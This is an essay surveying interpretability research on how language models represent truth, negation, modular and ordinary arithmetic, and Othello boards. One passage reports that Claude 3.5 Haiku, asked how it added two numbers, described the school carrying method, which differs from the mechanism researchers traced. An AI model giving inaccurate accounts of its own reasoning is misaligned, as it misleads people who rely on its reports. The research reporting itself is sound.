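Uniformity is close to the idea of a shared direction, and interventions can test whether the model uses the representation. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe can score well by tracking something that coincides with truth in the test questions, such as whether a claim is easy to verify online.

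Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't give a probability of 0.9 to both "even" and "odd". If few other features inside a network follow logical rules as closely as its representation of truth does, researchers might be able to find that representation by searching for coherence.

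### Searching for truth through consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", to remove the effect of the words themselves. A linear probe converted the results into two probabilities, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusted the probe to minimise the average of

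*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is the negation condition. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula doesn't include the right answers. A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as a perfect one, so the loss can't determine which output means "true" and which means "false". Burns and colleagues therefore tried both ways of labelling the probe's output and reported the more accurate one.

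Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt containing wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers seemed to have found the model's representation of truth by using logical consistency.

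### Why any feature can pass

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can't single out truth. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of questions, with a value of 1 or 0, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

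For example, *h* could be whether a question has exactly four words:

| Question | Right answer | *p*⁺, *p*⁻ for truth | Four words? | *p*⁺, *p*⁻ for word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | No | 0, 1 |
| Is iron a gas? | No | 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 |
| Is Rome in Italy? | Yes | 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 |
| Is ten less than two? | No | 0, 1 | No | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of exactly zero, although the one for word count gets only half the answers right. A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. For any set of questions, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value reverses the answers but doesn't change a slightly corrected version of the loss.

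The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. So Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned to predict her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

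A simpler method has no consistency condition and takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's calculation that this method was 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments. The original success therefore probably came more from comparing "Yes" and "No" texts, which makes truth easier to detect, than from requiring logical consistency.

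Stricter logical conditions would not solve the problem, because many different abstractions can satisfy them. For example, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label 20 unrelated statements true or false. Each extends consistently to all the negations and combinations of those statements, but only one matches the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point with the property of being true in some other possible world, which is as coherent as actual truth. Logic constrains only how the truth values of related sentences fit together, so even if everything a network represented were consistent, this wouldn't explain why it represented truth and not, say, what most people believe.

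### Truth directions and the word "not"

The converse question is whether representations that do track truth are consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements accurately, but on data that contained no negations. On a set of common facts, adding negated statements lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. Their probes also failed on negated statements when trained only on affirmative ones, but probes trained on both kinds worked on new topics.

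Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this pattern with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

**a** = **μ** + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P

where **μ** is the average for that topic and type of sentence, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Moving along the general direction **t**_G leads towards the true statements of both types. Moving along **t**_P leads towards the true affirmative statements but the false negated ones. With **t**_G = (1, 0), **t**_P = (0, 1) and the averages left out, an invented example looks like this:

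| Statement | Position | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements learns the direction (1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the last two. If **t**_P were longer, such as (0, 1.5), the probe would learn (1, 1.5) and get the negated statements backwards, which could explain accuracies as low as 40%. Training on all four statements gives (1, 0), which works for all of them.

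The second coordinate is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Italy, so it encodes whether the sentence would be true without "not". The model seems to represent both the underlying fact and the truth of the sentence as written. The abstraction score compares the steps from false to true, which are 2(**t**_G + **t**_P) for affirmative statements and 2(**t**_G − **t**_P) for negated ones. The score is 0 in the example and rises towards 1 as **t**_P shrinks.

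In Llama 3 8B, a random true statement scored higher along **t**_G than a random false one 98% of the time (an AUROC of 0.98, where chance is 0.5). Bürger and colleagues learned the direction from simple English statements, but it also worked for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or". They found a similar pair of directions in several other models. They didn't test whether changing the activations along these directions changes the models' output, and they note that other types of statement might reveal further dimensions.

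### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether consistency under negation varies between models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
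| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B matched an older model with more parameters, so size isn't the only factor. On affirmative statements about animals, the trained Llama model gave an AUROC of 1.0, while a version with random weights gave 0.50 to 0.58, which suggests that the direction isn't an artifact of the probes. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on "and" and "or" statements in Llama 3.1 8B, but did notably worse with "or" on three topics.

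The table may overstate the models' consistency, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, a score above 0.5 roughly means that **t**_G is longer than **t**_P, so the abstraction score is positive. The results fit the idea that the general direction becomes stronger relative to **t**_P in more capable models, but they come from one model family and six topics.

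Uniformity across subjects may hold only for some layers and prompts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers seem to pick up surface features and generalise less well, and that asking a model to judge correctness changes the directions the probes find.

### Falsehood, ignorance and impossibility

Contrast-consistent search also assumes that a model treats every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes for a single truth axis often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Separate probes for the three groups worked better, and the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites.

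This last result partly follows from the method. A probe for "true" has to separate true statements from both other groups, so three equally distinct groups would give directions 120 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5 rather than −1. The invented statements may also stand out only because their names are unfamiliar. A third group doesn't violate the laws of probability, because a model with no information about Staakess can consistently assign 0.5 to both the statement and its negation. Only the second term of Burns and colleagues' loss rules this out.

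Impossibility differs from both falsehood and ignorance. "Paris is in Italy" is false but describes a coherent situation, whereas nothing can be entirely red and not red at the same time. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a study of how language models represent plausibility, further distinguishes impossible events, which conflict with people's understanding of cause and effect, from inconceivable ones, which may violate the concepts behind that understanding.

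Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for an internal representation of incoherence in Gemma 3 4B. The 85 test statements included contradictions, paradoxes, open philosophical puzzles and coherent controls. The model labelled only 55.3% of them correctly and classified 58 as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Yet a linear probe on layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. Probes based on the statements' words or length reached at most 0.54. So the model seems to contain information about coherence that its answers don't reflect well. But all 85 statements were variations on 17 cases, and the coherent ones were all specially written as controls, so they might differ from the others in some other way. Comparing incoherent statements with coherent ones also can't show whether the model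 represents impossibility differently from ordinary falsehood.

### What happens to "not" inside a model

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gap between representations and answers. Six open models were given prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which some completed with "bird". On negated prompts, the models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one only 45–58% of the time. But adding the negation made the right answer more probable relative to the wrong one in 95–98% of cases. For example, if "bird" is 150 times as probable as "cow" without "not" and three times as probable with it, the model has responded to the negation but still gets the answer wrong.

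Part of the cause is that attention heads in later layers promote words associated with the prompt whether or not it contains a negation. Zhou and colleagues prevented attention heads in a certain layer and all later ones from bringing in information from other words. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best starting layer for each model. The experiment still shows that these models can process a negation correctly in their middle layers and then partly override the result.

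The researchers considered two ways a model could process a phrase such as "not gas". It could suppress words related to gas, or construct a representation of the whole phrase that promotes "solid" and "liquid". They found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B do both, but construction contributes more.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, described a cruder process. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that models repeated the original answer ("Madrid") in 37–71% of the cases where that answer had been right (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). When a model did change its answer, it typically weakened the retrieval of "Madrid" and promoted a favourite alternative, such as "Paris". Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. Logical exclusion should produce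 the opposite pattern, because being sure that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to rule out. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. "Not gas" leaves two obvious alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands.

Yoon and colleagues also found that negation has a shared direction. In Gemma 3 12B, the change that a negation caused at the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the mean change, which implies an abstraction score of very roughly 0.7 between individual examples. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases where the model had handled the negation properly. A model can therefore have and use an abstraction of "not" without being logically consistent.

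### Requirement or late product

One reading is that abstraction needs consistency. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a subject's beliefs have to be largely coherent to count as beliefs at all, and something similar seems to hold for an abstraction of truth. A state that stood for truth in affirmative sentences and falsehood in negated ones wouldn't work the same way across contexts. But this makes some consistency part of what it means to have the abstraction, so that consistency can't be what causes it. The argument also applies only to truth and similar concepts, since a direction that represents dogs doesn't have to encode anything about negation.

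The other reading is that models become consistent late, and only partly, as they become more capable. Bao and colleagues' results fit this reading, and so do some of Yoon and colleagues', in which Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters changed 39%, 47% and 63% of their answers under negation. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation condition almost perfectly. Capability doesn't fully explain consistency, though, because GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than the largest Gemma model but changed fewer of its answers under negation.

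The most direct evidence about how truth representations form comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. In each sequence, either both facts were correct or both had random answers, so a network that can tell whether the first fact is correct can predict the second one better. Knowing this reduces the average prediction loss by one bit if half the sequences are correct, and by about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

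The networks first memorised the facts and only later developed a linear direction for truth. In a simplified version of the model, the network adds a vector for the answer it has memorised and subtracts one for the answer it reads, and it does something similar for the subjects. If all these vectors have length 1, they cancel completely when the fact is correct, but when it is wrong, four different vectors remain, with a total squared length of 4. A normalisation step then turns this difference in length into a linear direction and makes the network more confident after a correct fact.

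This truth direction formed because correct facts occurred together in the training data. Logical consistency can't be the cause, since the data contained no negations or inferences. It is less certain that correct facts occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that "false" events cluster in news articles about twice as much as chance predicts, but labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A true report that a strike did not take place would therefore count as false.

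Human concepts also count against a strict requirement, because people would have no abstractions if abstraction required full consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Li and colleagues list some systematic errors from psychology, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. When people assign probabilities to three or more exhaustive possibilities, the total also tends to exceed 1, as it did for Jev, whose totals averaged 1.14.

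Some consistency might still help a network form certain abstractions. To test this, one could train otherwise identical language models on text with and without negated sentences and compare the abstraction scores of ordinary concepts, such as animals and cities. If the scores were the same, consistency under negation would not be what produced those concepts, even if it helped the models reason about them.

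## One general rule or many partial ones

A network can be perfectly consistent without having a general rule. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would contain no contradictions. Schoolchildren instead learn the 100 sums of two single digits and a procedure for carrying. The procedure reuses those 100 sums for every column, so it also works for numbers with 50 digits.

Unification means handling all the cases of a task with one reused mechanism, as the school method does. The opposite is a patchwork of partial rules, each covering some of the cases. The table is an extreme patchwork because it has a separate rule for every case, and many mechanisms fall somewhere in between. Ablation, or removing part of a mechanism, can help show where it falls. A child who forgot 6 + 9 would make a mistake whenever a 6 and a 9 appeared in the same column, while deleting one entry from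 the table would affect only one answer.

### Memorising first, generalising later

The clearest case of a network moving from many partial rules to one general rule is modular addition, the remainder arithmetic that Truong's small networks learned. On a clock, the numbers start again after 12, so 10 + 5 = 3. Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks like this in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such transformer had learned in 2023. Freeborn (2026) repeated the experiment in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, using remainders after division by 113. Freeborn trained the network on a random 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes between 6 and 8.

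Accuracy on the training pairs soon approached 100% while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low, because the network had memorised its examples. After much more training, accuracy on the test pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

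Why would anything change once a network gets every training pair right? In these experiments the main reason seems to be weight decay, which changes each training step to

*w* → *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w* + λ*w*)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. When the loss is almost zero, so is the first term in the brackets, but the second keeps pulling every weight towards zero. This favours solutions that need less weight in total. In an invented example, memorising might take one weight of size 3 for each pair, and a general rule might take 30 such weights however many pairs there are. The sum of the squared weights is then 9 per memorised pair and 270 for the rule. Memorising 20 pairs costs 180, which is cheaper than the rule, but memorising 1,000 pairs costs 9,000. Real networks don't store pairs this neatly, but the example shows why the amount of data could matter as well as the decay. It also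 fits Li and Webb's finding that shared variables formed only with enough training examples.

Freeborn, citing Power and colleagues, states that a network without weight decay keeps memorising indefinitely. This claim is probably too strong. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues reported grokking without an explicit penalty on weights and connected it to periodic instabilities in training. Freeborn's own training curve has sharp spikes that look like these instabilities, so weight decay may not be the only thing that moves a network away from a memorised solution.

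### The clock

On a clock face, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds by combining rotations this way.

The network represents a number by the position of a clock hand, as a cosine and a sine. It can't add the angles directly because it has only these coordinates, but multiplying them has the same effect:

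cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The coordinates are about (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. The first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The result, (0, 1), is the position of a hand at 90 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network takes the dot product of this result with the hand for each candidate, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The right answer scores 1, but 2 o'clock and 4 o'clock are only 30 degrees away and score 0.87. A second clock whose hand moves 150 degrees per hour separates them better. On that clock 7 is at 330 degrees and 8 is at 120 degrees, which again makes 450 degrees, and 3 is at 90 degrees. Adding the two scores gives:

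| Candidate | 30 degrees per hour | 150 degrees per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over its closest rival has grown from 0.13 to 1. Trained networks also use a few clocks that run at different speeds. Freeborn tested this by splitting the network's scores into waves of different frequencies. A memorising network should need many frequencies, because its scores follow no overall pattern. After grokking, a small set of frequencies accounted for most of the variation in the scores.

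### The pizza

Similar networks can learn a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, described small transformers that average the two hands instead of multiplying their coordinates. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock algorithm must multiply the two inputs at a stage where the pizza algorithm only adds them.

The average of the hands for 7 and 8 points halfway between them, to 225 degrees, or half past seven. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, which is 3 o'clock again. The hands for 11 and 4 are at 330 and 120 degrees. Their average points to 45 degrees, or half past one, and doubling that gives 90 degrees, which is also 3 o'clock. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre of the clock, so the possible answers divide the face into slices like a pizza.

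The averages differ in length, however. The one for 7 and 8 has a length of 0.97, and the one for 11 and 4 only 0.26. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for a candidate *c* as

|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *k* is the angle per step. The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the length of the average, and it makes the pizza's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. Two opposite hours, such as 1 and 7, cancel completely and leave no information about their sum. With a prime number such as 113 no two positions are exactly opposite, and a pair that gives a weak signal at one speed may give a strong one at another. But a pizza network should still show a trace of the difference between its inputs, which lets researchers distinguish it from a clock network.

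Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the layer doubles angles by checking its output for every input. This check doesn't show how the layer does the doubling, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* set out to explain.

Both algorithms are general, so the task favours a general rule but doesn't determine which one a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are two versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

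The prime number 59 has no divisors to use in this way, but a wave that repeats 15 times in 59 steps has a period of 3.93 steps. A neuron that follows this wave and responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it, so it roughly indicates the remainder after division by 4. Combining several groups of neurons with different periods narrows the answer to one number. The paper reports this pattern in both a pizza network and a clock network.

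This seems to unify the two accounts, though at a higher level of description. Multiplying and averaging still differ in how strongly they make a network prefer the right answer. The unification also shows that even in the best example of a general rule in a neural network, each group of neurons gives only partial information about the answer, and the network has to add their contributions together.

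### Sums as a bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in four models, including Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They first used patching to find the components that matter for short problems such as "226 − 68 =". By their measure, these components accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce the answers.

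The researchers then plotted when each neuron was active. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more probable. Others responded to properties such as an even first number. Suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68: the result is between 150 and 180, it is between 140 and 165, it is even, and it ends in 8. Each rule alone fits many numbers, but only the right answer, 158, satisfies all four, so it gets the most combined support. The next best candidates, such as 148, 160 and 168, satisfy three.

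Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as following at least one rule of this kind. To test whether the rules matter, they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, usually more than on problems it doesn't cover. This is what one would expect if the model uses many overlapping rules. Removing neurons for several rules that apply to the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

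Llama had more relevant neurons on average for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes. The neurons for the problems it got wrong gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

The team also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. Its rules accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. This looks very different from grokking. But of the saved versions the team studied, the one from step 23,000 was the first that was good at arithmetic, so the study can't show how the model first became good at it.

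### The same sums as rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same ability differently. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers on a kind of helix that combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 circle tracks the last digit, and the period-2 circle tracks whether a number is even.

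To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix position of the correct number. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 from inserting the model's own activity for the correct number. A general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

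Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with the clock algorithm, because the helix for the sum appears at the end of the problem. This is good evidence that the models produce a helix for the sum, but weaker evidence that they compute it with the clock algorithm, since the pizza algorithm also ends with a representation of the sum on a circle. The helix also fitted some tasks less well. For multiplication by 1.5, inserting the helix had an effect of 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose summary.

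Two of these models were also in Nikankin and colleagues' study, so the disagreement can't come only from differences between models. Part of it seems to be about how to describe the neurons. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 5 implements a partial rule, but it also marks a position on the circle with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circles exist but argue that they are only part of the mechanism, alongside rules for ranges and other patterns. Whether the neurons amount to one mechanism depends on whether the model reuses them together across different problems.

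### Reuse across tasks

Anthropic researchers found reuse of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and traced how it calculates 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". A parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method with carrying, which is not what they had traced.

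The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in very different texts, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses an entry in its addition table in contexts that don't look like arithmetic, much as a child reuses a single-digit sum in every column. But the examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

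The most thorough test of reuse is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which asked the open model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle, although it represents the months on one, like the weekdays that Engels and colleagues studied.

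Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activity between problems. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February, and such transfers worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly without intervention. Copying activity from a month question into an ordinary sum produced the expected number over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct. The copied activity also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Even when the model got the month question wrong, the transfer produced the right sum 63% of the time, so many of those errors arose when the model converted the sum back to a month.

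Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18, did most of that layer's addition. Removing them lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that part of the layer lowered it only to 86%. These 28 included all the neurons that mattered for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. The 28 neurons formed separate clusters for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The two neurons for odd and even numbers mainly reduced the probability the model gave to neighbouring answers.

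This is strong evidence against a pure patchwork of separate rules, because damage to one small set of neurons affects several tasks. It also shows how partial rules can belong to a general mechanism. But the mechanism is not fully general, since Llama 3.1 8B did poorly when the researchers explicitly asked for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. They also had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to change answers by moving the model's activity around them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* repeats this caveat and describes the account as incomplete.

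Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, suggests that the reuse arises because a model has a limited number of parameters for many related tasks. That's plausible, but a study of a finished model can't test it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) comes slightly closer to a test, reporting that further training of Llama 3.1 8B sharpened its existing base-10 circles. Once a general mechanism exists, it may be easier for training to improve it than to build a separate one for each task.

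### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the arrangement of discs, which can change a lot in a single turn.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a transformer they trained to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, without giving it the rules or the board. It still predicted legal moves very accurately, even when they had removed large parts of the tree of possible games from the training data, so it can't simply have memorised games.

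They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activity. According to Freeborn, non-linear probes on the middle layers identified whether a square was black, white or empty with about 2% error. Similar probes failed on a network with random weights. To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until a probe read a different disc on one square, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain if the network only matches familiar sequences of moves.

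Why did the probes need to be non-linear? Nanda found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, as "mine" or "theirs", instead of encoding its colour:

| Disc | Player to move | Network's code |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine (+1) |
| Black | White | Theirs (−1) |
| White | Black | Theirs (−1) |
| White | White | Mine (+1) |

The network's code averages to zero over both players' turns for black and white discs alike, so a linear probe for colour can't use it, but a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" works well. The network's code also suits the task better than a colour code would, because the same rules then apply to both players. A researcher who tried only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

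Nikankin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, who concluded that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves with many heuristics. The network nonetheless looks like a clear case of a general world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation behind the data. One heuristic might be that if a player has just moved at A4, B4 held an opponent's disc and C4 holds the player's own, then the disc at B4 now belongs to the player. A network can learn such cases separately, even though the rules of Othello apply the same test in every direction from every square.

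The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. The network computes the board with local rules and then uses the result. The coding of each square can therefore be an abstraction even if the network has no single rule for updating it.

### Routes without a coherent map

Different histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. For example, a driver at a street corner has the same options whichever route led there. Vafa and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York, then checked whether the models accepted the same continuations after different routes to one place and whether the models distinguished places with different possible continuations.

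The models almost always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually recover the current location, but the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' outputs implied, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others. Detours at about 1% of turns could reduce the share of successful journeys from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

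Legal turns are a weak test because many street corners allow the same turns. A model that confused two such corners would pass until their streets led to different places. The probe results are also weaker evidence than they seem because, although the location may be present in the network's activity, the network doesn't reliably use it to treat two routes to the same place alike.

One reply is that the training data mattered. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and the model trained on randomly generated games did much better than the one trained on championship games. Random games include many bad moves and unusual positions that experts avoid. Taxi journeys that follow the shortest route similarly contain few examples of recovering from a wrong turn. This explains some of the incoherence, but it also means that a model could predict ordinary journeys almost perfectly without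 a coherent map.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues applied a related test to physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law, in which gravity is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. But its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions, they found an implausible law that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

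The model clearly hadn't learned Newtonian forces in an easily reusable form, but it may still have learned another general rule. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity, and someone who knows a planet's ellipse and period can predict its position without calculating a force. A good test for this kind of rule would check whether the model represented the shape and size of each ellipse.

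Freeborn's experiment with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars shows how much the form of the output can matter. One version learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of time. It fitted the data and captured some real regularities, but did not directly give the shape of the orbit. A second version had to choose the parameters of an elliptical orbit and calculate the positions from them. It found an eccentricity of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn had built Kepler's ellipses into this version, so the result shows that the right restrictions make a general description easier to find, but not that a network would find ellipses without them.

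### When a patchwork gives way

Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, offers a general explanation for these mixed results. The argument is that patchworks are the default, for three reasons:

1. **They are available.** Large networks can fit the same data in many ways. They can even memorise random labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017.
2. **They are easy to discover.** Gradient descent makes small improvements, and a rule that fixes some cases is easier to reach in this way than one that fixes them all.
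3. **They are stable.** Once the partial rules predict well enough, the loss gives little reason to reorganise them.

On this account, a network generally moves beyond a patchwork of partial rules only if it is under sustained pressure for simplicity and the data contain a simple regularity that its architecture can represent. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that the way a network receives its inputs also matters. The thesis describes a tendency, and Freeborn notes that architectures with built-in symmetries should find unified solutions more easily.

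Modular addition fits the thesis best, unsurprisingly, since Freeborn developed it partly from that case. Weight decay supplied the pressure, and the regularity came from rotations. The streets of New York fit the thesis differently, because a street map is mostly a long list of particular facts that no short rule could replace. A model could still gain from having one state for each place.

Arithmetic in language models is harder to explain. Freeborn treats it as a case where the conditions were missing, partly because language models break numbers into pieces. But Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that the models represent as single tokens, so broken-up numbers can't explain the heuristics they found. Language models are also usually trained with weight decay and don't reach zero loss on ordinary text, so the argument from stability doesn't carry over directly. A better version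 would be that arithmetic is so rare in text that getting better at it reduces the total loss very little.

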